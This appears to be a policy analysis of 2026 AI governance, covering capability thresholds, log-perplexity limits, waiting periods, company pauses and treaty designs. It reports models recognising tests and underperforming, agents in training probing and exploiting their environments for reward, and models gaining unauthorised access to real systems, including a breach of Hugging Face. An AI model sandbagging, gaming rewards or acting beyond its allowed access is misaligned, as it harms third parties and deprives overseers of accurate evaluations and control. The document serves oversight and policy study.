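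This gap makes it hard to place a threshold. A computer can check whether a program runs, so a threshold based on coding is easy to apply, but it might be met while models still choose research directions badly. A threshold based on good research judgment would prevent that false trigger, but people would have to score the answers and could disagree about whether a model had passed. Recent models can also recognise tests, according to *Measuring alignment eval tells* (Girit, Hariharan and Shor, 2026), and models may underperform on them.

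### AI's share of AI research

If AI does most of the work of building its successors, capabilities could grow faster than people can check them. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that developers publish how much of their research AI does, how they allocate their compute, and how well people oversee AI agents.

A share is hard to turn into a threshold because its effect is so uneven. Suppose that AI does a share s of the work instantly and people do the rest at their old pace. Research then speeds up by a factor of

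1/(1 − s).

If AI does 50% of research work, research goes twice as fast. At 90% it goes ten times as fast, and at 95%, twenty times. So an error of five percentage points barely changes the estimated speed at 50%, but can double it at 90%. Real gains would be smaller, since AI's work takes time and people have to check some of it, but a threshold near 100% would still require very precise measurement.

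It also matters what the share counts, because a trigger based on lines of code would go off much earlier than one based on productivity. Anthropic reported that its contributors were merging eight times as much code per day as before AI. Thomas Kwa of METR argued that, on standard economic assumptions, this meant coding agents had made individual researchers more than twice as productive.

METR tried to measure the overall effect at Anthropic. It found that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, according to the summary in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026). The uncertainty range was 1.3 to 3 times, and METR thought AI probably accounted for most of the increase. But according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most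 of the evidence that METR had found most informative, and much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations.

In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a pseudonymous blogger offers an alternative explanation for Anthropic's faster progress. OpenAI's progress also roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when it introduced models that reason at length before answering, and AI agents were not yet good enough to explain that. Anthropic may simply have had the same jump a year later. If so, METR measured a single improvement in training methods, which need not lead to further acceleration. A trigger based on the pace of progress would have gone off whether or not AI had started to speed up its own development.

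### How log-perplexity works

Log-perplexity, also called pretraining loss, measures how badly a language model predicts text it has not seen. It measures the result of *pretraining* alone, the stage in which the model learns to predict the next token in a huge collection of text. It does not cover later training, much of it *reinforcement learning*, which rewards the model for solving problems and behaving well.

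Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". The model reads the first three words, and the tester notes the probability it gave to "chocolate" as the next one. The tester does this for every token in a test text, takes the negative natural logarithm of each probability and averages them:

L = −(1/N) × (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N),

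where N is the number of tokens and each p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. If the probabilities for three tokens were 0.5, 0.8 and 0.25, the logarithms would give 0.69, 0.22 and 1.39, and L would be 0.77. A perfect predictor would score zero. A score of 0.90 corresponds to a typical probability of about 41% for the right token, and a score of 0.70 to about 50%.

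### OpenAI's proposed limits

On 22 November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, released figures that the company had kept secret because they would reveal its progress to competitors. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) argued that developers should use log-perplexity to compare their models and as a basis for shared safety standards.

In the main passage of his proposal, quoted in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026), Pachocki expects "further transformative capabilities" as models enter a window of roughly 0.68 to 0.70. He does not know what they will be and says developers may not be testing for them. He also expects existing methods of checking models' behaviour to get worse. He therefore proposes "common limits", based on perplexity and other measurements, that developers would not cross until people could understand and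 monitor AI well enough to meet a concrete milestone. His example is a successor to chain-of-thought monitors, which check the reasoning a model writes out before it answers.

A limit on log-perplexity could help with mismatch, because it would stop developers before they reached capabilities that nobody had listed. A capability test can only find dangers that somebody thought to test for. The World Bank's Ebola terms missed a large outbreak in one country for a similar reason. The limit would also apply whether people or AI systems had done the research.

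But the proposal is only part of an automatic trigger. Pachocki named a window in which he expects new capabilities, but he did not set the limit. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) points out that he did not name a determiner either. He did say how the response would end, unlike the drafters of Article 16 and the Glenn Amendment, but somebody would have to judge whether a new monitor was good enough. Zach Stein-Perlman, replying to Davidmanheim, doubted that anyone would soon find strong evidence that it was safe to resume. Companies eager to continue could accept weak evidence, and strict judges might never let them resume.

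Nobody yet knows which dangers would appear at which score. The weaknesses Pachocki listed in his idea include the gap between perplexity and tests that people can act on, and the unknown lowest score that any model could reach. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky remarked that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which point on OpenAI's graph. The window of 0.68 to 0.70 is an extrapolation from recent progress, so the danger could begin before it or well after it.

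### The same score on different texts

OpenAI calculated its figures on a fixed set of text from its own code. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Anthropic uses its own data and units, so only the shapes of the two companies' curves are comparable. Some text is more predictable than other text, so a limit of 0.70 set on one company's text might be easy to reach on another's.

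Companies also divide text into tokens differently. Davidmanheim notes that Anthropic's models use many more tokens per word than OpenAI's, which lowers their score per token. Suppose one model splits a 1,000-word text into 1,300 tokens and scores 0.90 on each, for a total of 1,170. A second model splits it into 1,700 tokens and scores 0.70 on each, for a total of 1,190. The second model looks much better per token, although it predicted the whole text slightly worse.

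Dividing the total by the number of characters would solve this problem, and OpenAI staff quickly replied that this would be easy. Larsen and colleagues also think a third party could make a shared test text fairly easily. The third party would have to keep the text secret and replace it if it leaked, because a model that had trained on it would score far too well. It would also need plenty of text. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) notes that OpenAI admits it used only a small amount, and that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects the shape of the curve is partly an artefact of measurement.

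### What later training hides

The most serious objection to log-perplexity is that it does not account for reinforcement learning. Kaplan compared OpenAI's published scores with the models' results on a capability index, and oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) gives the figures.

| Model | Log-perplexity (lower is better) | Capability index (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
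| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o1 predict text equally well, but o1 scores 15.5 points higher on the index because OpenAI trained it to reason. A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but not o3, the more capable model. Similarly, Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same pretraining loss but scored 130, 133 and 140.

The index has flaws. Anthropic adapted it from one that the research group Epoch AI built by combining many tests, and a set of online notes, *Epoch AI*, warns that scores on the two versions are not directly comparable. A forum post, *general capability and capabilities generally have no good y*, adds that the size of a point on such an index depends on modelling assumptions, so a ten-point rise may represent different amounts of progress at different parts of the scale. Even so, the difference between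 GPT-4o and o3 is far too large to be an accident of scoring, so log-perplexity is still an incomplete measure. Don't Worry About the Vase finds little difference in pretraining between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came almost three years later and could do far more.

A limit might even make this problem worse. If developers could not improve pretraining, they would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks could be more dangerous. Larsen and colleagues find it plausible that later training alone could turn an existing pretrained model into a superhuman AI researcher. That system could then probably build more capable ones without breaking the limit.

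Developers would also keep discovering better pretraining methods while they waited, which Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, reports as one of Anthropic's concerns. If someone then stole the methods, or a company broke the agreement, much of the delayed progress could arrive at once. Larsen and colleagues reply that almost every way of slowing AI has this drawback, and that the delay would still be worthwhile unless faster progress later did more harm than the extra time did good. They support the proposal despite its gaps but would prefer to also limit research on pretraining methods.

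### Making a good model score badly

A developer could also get around the limit by worsening its model's score without making the model much less useful. Larsen and colleagues imagine a capable model that never writes the letter Z. It gives that letter a probability of zero, and since the negative logarithm of zero is infinite, one Z in the test text makes its log-perplexity infinite. An auditor would easily notice this trick but could miss subtler ones. Auditors would need to read the training code and data, and perhaps briefly train the model themselves to bring out abilities the developer had hidden.

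Even an honestly measured score can rank models wrongly, because it heavily penalises confident mistakes. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) shows mathematically that perplexity does not always favour the more accurate model. Suppose one model gives the right token a probability of 99% in nine cases out of ten and 0.1% in the tenth. Its log-perplexity is 0.70. Another model gives the right token 60% in eight cases and 30% in the other two, where it gives a wrong token a higher probability. Its log-perplexity is 0.65, which is better because lower, although its top choice is right in eight cases rather than nine. This effect is unlikely to explain large differences between models, but it can matter when the window is only 0.02 wide.

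Davidmanheim still thinks log-perplexity is harder to game than most alternatives, as long as nobody sabotages it. That seems right, because a company that wants a lower capability score can put less effort into the test, perhaps without anyone noticing, whereas a strange log-perplexity would stand out against the company's earlier curve.

### Eleven months or seven weeks

The width of the window determines how much warning it gives. If log-perplexity falls at a steady rate r, the time it takes to fall by an amount d is

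t = d/r.

Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's data on 13 models. From 2022 to early 2026, log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year. From February 2026 it fell by about 0.156 a year, seven times as fast. Crossing the window from 0.70 to 0.68 would take

- 0.02/0.022 = 0.91 years, or about 11 months, at the old rate;
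- 0.02/0.156 = 0.13 years, or about 47 days, at the new one.

Eleven months would be enough to test models, negotiate and perhaps pass a law. In less than seven weeks, a government could do little more than carry out a response it had already prepared. To get six months' notice before a model reached 0.70, a government would need a first threshold of about 0.71 at the old rate, but about 0.78 at the new one. The 0.78 threshold would cause more false triggers because a model would cross it when there was much less evidence of danger.

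Log-perplexity also falls in jumps from one release to the next. At the new rate, models released three months apart would differ by about 0.04, so one of a company's models could be above the window and its next below it. A rule that applied only to released models might therefore give no warning. Developers can measure log-perplexity during pretraining, so the rule should require them to test it regularly then and report when it crosses a threshold.

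The new rate may not last. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argues that OpenAI had struggled for two years to scale up its pretraining and then released the accumulated improvements together. If so, the steep fall was a one-off catch-up. Another reason for caution is that the sharp change appears in OpenAI's perplexity data but not in two broader capability indexes. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), METR has suggested that this may be because log-perplexity measures only how well models predict the next token, while models also differ in how well they use several output tokens.

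Drafters should still plan for the shorter time, seven weeks. Preparing too early would involve some expense, but if they plan for eleven months and get only seven weeks, the model may be finished before they have agreed on who should test it.

### Combining the measurements

Kaplan recommends using several measurements together, including general capability, the ability to evade monitoring and how much AI speeds up AI research. They work best together if each triggers a step that allows for its weaknesses. A planned training run above 10^25 operations could require the developer to notify an outside tester. Each fall of 0.02 in log-perplexity during the run could trigger new capability tests, as could any large programme of reinforcement learning, which log-perplexity would not capture. Work would halt only in response to the results of those tests or a sharp rise in AI's share of research.

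A false trigger from compute or log-perplexity would then lead to a round of testing rather than a halt, so drafters could set both thresholds low. But testers would have to work quickly. At the 2026 rate, a new round would be due about every seven weeks, so a three-month round would still be under way when the next one was due to start.

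## Writing government and treaty rules for AI capabilities

A measurement has no effect until a law, contract or treaty ties a response to it, and few do this for AI yet. In June 2026 the American government forced Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, and that summer OpenAI and Anthropic each paused some of their training. In all three cases, people mostly worked out the response after the event.

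### Eighteen days in June

On 12 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter requiring a licence before any foreign national anywhere in the world, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, could use its Mythos and Fable models. The letter arrived at 5:21 pm, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). The company had no quick way to separate foreign users from American ones, so it switched off both models for everyone.

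The evidence was thin, at least as Anthropic described it. *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Mayer Brown, says an American company had reportedly told senior officials that researchers could get past the safeguards on the models' hacking skills. *Fable's return and fallout* attributes the discovery to researchers at Amazon. Anthropic said that the letter gave no details and that the demonstration it had seen found only a few minor flaws, which were already known and which other public models could also find. But Anthropic had an interest in playing down the problem, and it later added safeguards to deal with it, so the complaint probably had some substance.

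Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, told a congressional committee that Lutnick's order had not gone through an interagency review and did not require one, S&P Global (2026) reports. On 26 June Lutnick let a group of trusted American organisations use Mythos again, citing progress in negotiations and Anthropic's commitment to work with the government on security assessments. The department lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, according to DW, and Fable returned the next day.

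The order's legal basis was untested. Mayer Brown notes that the department had never treated access to an AI model as an export, and had stated in published opinions that remote use of software was not an export. A customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order.

The response was fast enough, since one official could act alone and the models were offline within hours of the letter. The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, argues that the US government could already make companies slow down with almost no preparation, and the June order supports that view. A written rule could have added a requirement to state the evidence and a response suited to the danger, such as blocking hacking requests while testers checked the safeguards. Export law offered only a ban on foreign users, which in practice became a ban on everyone. By the earlier formula, such a broad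 response needs stronger evidence than a narrow one.

### Pauses inside the companies

OpenAI's pause came after its AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a hacking test. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company first stopped research runs in which its models could execute code or reach the internet. It then paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release, and held back its largest planned run for longer.

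OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to check its own tests. On 30 July Anthropic reported three incidents in which its models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems because an outside tester had mistakenly left an internet connection open. Five days later the UK AI Security Institute reported that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions online during a separate test.

| | Commerce Department | OpenAI | Anthropic |
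|---|---|---|---|
| Who decided | The commerce secretary | The company | The company |
| Evidence | A reported way around the safeguards | The Hugging Face breach, and early signs that its next model was a highly capable hacker | Its own review and the British report |
| What stopped | All use of two models | Some training for two weeks, and the largest run until 28 August | Outside hacking tests, some internal ones, and higher-risk training for several weeks |
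| What ended it | New safeguards and a promise to cooperate | Tighter isolation and monitoring of training | New monitoring, stronger isolation and rules for outside testers |

When Anthropic published *Improving our alignment and security efforts* on 31 August 2026, some of its training environments were still paused because staff had not yet reviewed them or updated their monitoring.

A written trigger that paused a training run whenever agents began probing their surroundings could have stopped OpenAI's agents before the Hugging Face breach. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that in one training run, agents increasingly learned to probe and exploit their surroundings when their tools failed, and some earned rewards for doing so. The trigger would also have interrupted runs in which the probing was harmless.

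OpenAI did have one relevant commitment in its Preparedness Framework, the company's if-then policy, which requires stronger protections for a model that reaches a "Critical" level of hacking skill. On 7 August OpenAI decided that its next model, Astra, might be at that level and added monitoring without waiting for proof. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed the finding on 1 September, four days after the company restarted its largest training run.

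The company has also adopted a much faster trigger. If its monitoring system flags a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. This is a default finding with a very short deadline, which is reasonable because pausing one run does little harm and is easy to reverse.

Its weakness is that the staff work for the company whose run they would be stopping. Anthropic found that its reviewers had sometimes dismissed warnings about faulty training environments as false alarms, so those environments stayed in use longer than they should have.

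### Rules that trigger a response and rules that permit one

Laws and proposals on advanced AI differ in whether they require a response or only allow an official to choose one. Those in the table include both approaches.

| Measure | Condition | Determiner | Response | Override | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | A critical safety incident | The developer | Report within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | The state may accept an equivalent federal report | In force since January 2026 |
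| EU AI Act | Training compute above 10^25 operations | The developer at first, then the European Commission | Notify the Commission within two weeks and manage the risks | The developer can argue that the model is not a systemic risk | In force |
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act | Training compute above 10^26 operations | The Energy Department | No release unless the developer takes part in federal testing | None while the developer refuses | Introduced in the Senate in September 2025 |
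| US executive order of June 2026 | A "covered frontier model" | The government and the developer | Cooperation before release | Participation is officially voluntary | Framework not published |
| Amodei's power to block | An "unacceptable risk to the public" | The government | It may block release, training or internal use | A defined administrative process | Outline, November 2026 |
| Amodei's waiting period | A frontier model with "significantly greater capabilities" | Not settled | No use in improving later models for 60 to 90 days | An agency could lengthen the wait | Outline, November 2026 |

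The first three contain real triggers, but they lead to reports, risk management or testing, and none halts training. The Senate bill, from Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, comes closest to a halt. It bans the release of a model if the developer refuses testing, but not if the model does badly in the tests. The EU's law also lets the Commission order a developer to restrict or withdraw a model, but the Commission can choose not to.

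The executive order is the hardest to classify. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* calls the framework "voluntary" in name only. The administration reportedly finished the framework in early August but declined to publish it. Because the whole procedure is secret, and not just the threshold, outsiders can't check whether officials treat every company alike.

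Anthropic's draft bill has a more specific condition, an imminent risk to more than 50 people or of more than $1 billion in damage. SB 53 uses the same two figures to define a catastrophic risk. The figures describe harm that has not yet happened, so somebody has to forecast it rather than measure it. The word "imminent" is also a problem, because a model that helps to build a more dangerous successor over six months might pose no imminent risk on any particular day.

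The last two rows come from a set of principles by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. The power to block permits a response but does not require one. Amodei asks for a process that would prevent "arbitrary, secretive judgement calls" (quoted in Lifland 2026, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*). Anthropic had made a similar request after the June order. Eli Lifland, of the AI Futures Project, supports the power but doubts that any process can prevent disputed judgements while methods of assessing risk are so poor. He is probably right, although a process could at least require officials to publish their reasons.

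Amodei also wants federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed, according to *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026). This would give a reluctant federal official less control, since a state could still apply its own trigger. But a developer might then face several thresholds for the same model, with different authorities deciding whether they have been met.

### Waiting before a model helps to build the next

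The waiting period is meant to slow *recursive self-improvement*, in which AI models help build better ones. AI companies already use models for small parts of this work, such as writing code that filters data. At the extreme, a model could build its successor without human involvement, and that successor could do the same. Amodei's proposal would allow a developer to finish a much stronger model but require a wait before using it to improve the capabilities of later models. The wait would initially be 60 to 90 days, and an agency could extend it substantially.

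Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait, as an experiment, for each model that advances the frontier of what AI can do, and the wait could grow, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026). Constantin reports in *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (2026) that the company has also delayed its next model by six weeks, to January, and is moving more than 100 staff to safety work.

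The required wait is simple to verify, because anyone with access to the company's records can check a date. The condition that triggers it is much less clear. If only a "significantly greater" improvement starts the wait, a developer could avoid it by training ten slightly better models in a row. Covering every improvement would close that gap, but a small update would then bring the same wait as a major advance. The rule could instead compare each new model with the last one that completed a wait, so that small gains would add up.

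Developers could also dispute what counts as improving capabilities. A tool that finds faults in training data might make a model both safer and more capable. If the rule exempted all safety research, companies would have a reason to relabel other work as safety research.

#### Whether the wait is long enough

In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström makes a simple estimate of how long Anthropic's version would delay the point where people lose control. He assumes that this point is six model generations away and that no progress happens during each 14-day wait. The total delay would then be 6 × 14 = 84 days. He thinks the company should stop altogether, whatever its competitors do.

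More detailed estimates are mostly lower, because researchers would keep working with the previous model. Suppose that they make progress at a fraction v of the speed they would reach with the new one. A wait of w days then costs them

w(1 − v)

days of progress. If the old model lets them work at 70% of the new speed, a 60-day wait loses 18 days. If it lets them work at only 30%, the wait loses 42. The wait therefore slows research more when each new model is a bigger help than the last, which is also when self-improvement is most dangerous.

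Lifland ran the proposals through the AI Futures Project's model of AI progress. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the same group's model to estimate how long such a period would delay "superintelligence", AI far more capable than people.

| Measure | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work | Delay to superintelligence |
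|---|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60-day wait | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months | 126 days |

Lifland's figures in the second row cover waits of 60 to 90 days. He estimates that Anthropic's six-week postponement delays dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because other research continues. The two sets of estimates broadly agree, but they rely on the same underlying model, so an error in that model could affect both.

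In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argued that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. On these estimates, a 60-day wait would provide about four months. An agency might lengthen the wait, but it would then need evidence and political support when companies most wanted to move ahead.

There is still a good case for a short wait. Lifland thinks Anthropic's version is useful practice, and testers need some time with a finished model before it starts changing the next one. But the wait would end even if they found something alarming. In Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, argued that pacing should mean enough time to meet reasonable safety standards. A law could set a minimum wait of 60 days and also require an independent evaluator's approval before the wait ended.

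Lifland would prefer to cap the computing power that companies use for AI research. A cap would apply continuously and not depend on anyone deciding that a model was dangerous. However, like limits on training compute, it would weaken as methods improved.

#### Whether it favours incumbents

Critics of Anthropic suspect that its calls for caution serve its business. Scientific American reported that an earlier call for a pause came days after the company confidentially filed to sell shares to the public, and soon after investors valued it at nearly $1 trillion. Sceptics think such warnings can draw regulators' attention to the most advanced AI while Anthropic keeps racing to build it.

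This objection applies more to testing and risk assessments than to the wait. A small company would struggle to afford the large compliance department that an established one could easily pay for. A waiting period that covers only frontier models mainly slows the leading companies and gives smaller competitors time to catch up. Amodei also opposes letting companies use compliance with AI law as a shield against lawsuits, a protection that large companies would normally welcome. This doesn't prove that Anthropic's motives are pure, but a rule can be worthwhile even if the company that wrote it benefits.

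#### Whether it helps China

If American companies wait and Chinese ones do not, the American lead shrinks. According to Mowshowitz's summary, Amodei answers this objection by saying that the American lead is large enough for reasonable precautions and that the United States can slow China in other ways. Amodei supports three bills to slow China, including one on chip security. He opposes a pause, partly because he does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first.

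The reply works only for a short wait. A four-month delay would leave half of an eight-month lead, or more if export controls also slowed China. But no plausible American lead could cover the many years of delay that Lifland thinks safety may require. He would pause AI research as soon as possible and try to negotiate with China, resuming only if China seemed determined to race. A unilateral pause would show that the United States was serious, but it would also give China some of what it wanted before the talks produced anything.

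### Evaluators inside the companies

Someone must be able to check whether a company is keeping to a waiting period or a pause. Amodei's September plan would use embedded evaluators, who are outside experts with access similar to an employee's. They would check that a company kept its safety commitments, report incidents and help assess how it trained its models. He compares them to the supervisors regulators sometimes place in banks. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, says that Anthropic has begun working with such evaluators, and that the White House Accord on Super Intelligence recommended similar steps across the industry.

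These evaluators can supply evidence, but they can't issue orders or fines, and they don't yet have the authority to declare that a condition has been met and trigger a response. They could find problems that nobody acts on in time, as Silicon Valley Bank's examiners did.

Evaluators' independence also depends on how much they can publish. Anthropic can't veto METR's reports but can require narrow redactions, according to its October announcement, *An update on independent evaluators*. Such redactions can be substantial, and they removed a lot from METR's October assessment of the company. Some company secrets are worth protecting, including methods that would help competitors build dangerous models. An agency could receive the full report while the public received the redacted one.

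A law could make the evaluators determiners by requiring the affected work to stop if a serious finding is still unresolved after 14 days, unless an agency overrules the finding in writing. The company would then gain nothing by delaying its answer. But evaluators might hesitate to record a finding that would stop a billion-dollar training run, especially if the company could decline to renew their contract. The agency should therefore choose and pay them.

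### What a treaty would have to settle

Anthropic suggested in 2026 that a credible pause requires settling what triggers it, what ends it and who adjudicates. These questions are harder to settle between countries because no agency has authority over both sides. Proposals for international action on AI differ widely on them.

| Proposal | Condition | Verification | Response | How a rival could cheat |
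|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional treaty (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) | Auditors find an unacceptable risk in a model above a compute threshold | National AI safety institutes audit models, security and management | The institutes can pause development | Hide a model from auditors, or influence its own institute |
| Halt to superintelligence (Machine Intelligence Research Institute, 2025) | Training or research beyond set limits | Tracking of chips, inspections and intelligence | Prohibition, with action against violators | Use secret chips or more efficient methods |
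| Global Call for AI Red Lines (2025) | An AI use or behaviour that governments agree to ban | Left to negotiators | Left to negotiators | Exploit a loosely worded ban |
| Threatened sabotage (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) | A rival's bid for AI dominance | Mostly espionage | Cyberattacks, then possibly physical attacks | Conceal or disperse the project |

#### A treaty that pauses only if risk rises

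Rebecca Scholefield, Samuel Martin and Otto Barten reviewed earlier proposals and recommended a treaty that would let development continue under supervision. As with companies' if-then commitments, governments that disagree about whether advanced AI is dangerous could still sign it, because development would pause only if auditors found an unacceptable risk.

The proposal specifies who decides whether the condition is met, which many others don't. But the institutes would have to decide in each case what counts as "unacceptable". An American institute might be more reluctant to halt an American company than a Chinese one. Mixed teams could reduce this bias, though each government would worry that the other's auditors would steal what they saw.

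#### A treaty that stops training now

Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned about superintelligence, drafted an agreement whose limits would apply from the start rather than after a warning sign. A coalition led by the United States and China would ban training above 10^24 operations, a tenth of the EU's threshold, and restrict research that could lead to superintelligence. Owners would have to place groups of more than 16 advanced chips, or their equivalent, under monitoring.

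The limit on chips has to be that low because many small groups are easier to hide than one large computing centre. Suppose that an H100, the Nvidia chip that the draft uses as its unit, performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second. Sixteen of them would need

10^24 / (16 × 4 × 10^14) ≈ 1.6 × 10^8 seconds,

or about five years, to reach the training limit. If better methods cut the compute needed for a given capability to a fifth each year, the same chips could train an equally capable model in about 72 days after two years of progress. This is why the draft restricts research as well as chips.

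Research is much harder to inspect. A scientist can test an idea on permitted equipment, or simply write it down, and much of the work that makes training more efficient looks like ordinary computer science. The drafters propose legal bans and several kinds of verification, but they acknowledge that new methods could make the agreement less effective and that governments don't yet have the political will for it.

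The halt would last until AI could be developed without the dangers the agreement is meant to prevent, which leaves governments to argue about what would prove this. Similarly, a public statement that the Future of Life Institute organised in October 2025 calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely, but it does not say who would judge whether these conditions had been met.

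#### Red lines

The Global Call for AI Red Lines, launched at the United Nations in September 2025, asked governments to agree by the end of 2026 on things that AI must never do or be used for. More than 200 prominent people signed it. It called for clear, verifiable limits and strong enforcement, but left governments to choose the limits. Its main use is to build support for a condition before anyone negotiates what happens when that condition is met.

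Rules on AI capabilities are likely to be very hard to word. In Beijing in March 2024, a group of Chinese and Western scientists proposed that no AI system should be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance. By late 2026 AI was doing a growing share of the work of building its successors, but people still approved the work in some sense. One government could say that a manager's general permission was enough, while another could demand approval of every change. A treaty would need to specify which decisions a person must make, and require records that inspectors could check.

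#### Sabotage as the response

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang describe a form of deterrence that needs no treaty. They argue that if a state seemed about to gain a decisive advantage from AI, its rivals would resort to sabotage. The rivals might begin with covert cyberattacks that spoil a training run and could eventually bomb data centres. They call this "mutual assured AI malfunction", by analogy with nuclear deterrence, and think it already describes the position of the great powers.

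Sabotage avoids the problem that ruined the Baruch Plan, the 1946 proposal to control atomic energy, because no state can veto another's attack. Each state decides for itself whether the condition for attacking has been met. But this gives a fearful government great freedom to act on bad evidence, and the target has no court or committee where it can show that the project is harmless.

The political scientist Jason Ross Arnold argues that such projects are also hard to observe. Unlike missile silos, which stay in one place, major AI advances can come from better methods and require no new buildings. Spies might therefore miss a dangerous project or mistake an ordinary project for a dangerous one. If the final advance takes only weeks, the rival might learn of it too late.

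Hendrycks and his co-authors recommend that states agree on a ladder of escalation and build data centres away from cities so that an attack would kill fewer people. These steps would help, but a state that hides its computers to prevent sabotage also makes them harder to inspect under a treaty. The threat of sabotage also has no built-in end, so rivals can keep delaying one another without ever agreeing on what would make superintelligence safe.

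### A hotline and a limited right to pause

The United States and China took a smaller step in September 2026, when the White House announced during a state visit a hotline for reporting AI incidents. Amodei welcomed it in his November essay. The hotline can help prevent a false trigger, though it does not limit what either country can build. If an American company's agents escaped from a test and attacked a Chinese bank, China might think the American government was responsible. An early call with technical evidence could persuade China to wait. The call would be less convincing if the two countries had never exchanged evidence before, so they should practise exchanging it after minor incidents.

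The hotline could later support a brief pause that either government could start. For example, each country might have the right to halt the largest training runs on both sides for 60 days once a year. The halt would begin within 48 hours of notice, and inspectors would check that the chips were idle or doing permitted work. As with snapback, a government that preferred to ignore the danger could not block the response.

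The country that is behind would have more reason to abuse this right. If both countries stopped training, the gap between them would stay about the same, but a country that kept training in secret could gain up to 60 days on its rival. Even without cheating, the country behind could use the halt to study the leader's published methods. Limiting each country to one halt a year would keep the lost training time to about four months a year if both used their right.

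Those limits would also make the pause easier to lift. Training would resume after 60 days unless a joint panel of evaluators, with equal numbers from each country, agreed that a specific danger remained. The leader would be more likely to sign on those terms because its own evaluators could prevent an indefinite halt. But they could also end a pause that was still needed. If training instead stayed stopped until the panel agreed to resume it, the rule would protect better against a real danger, but either country could prolong the halt indefinitely.
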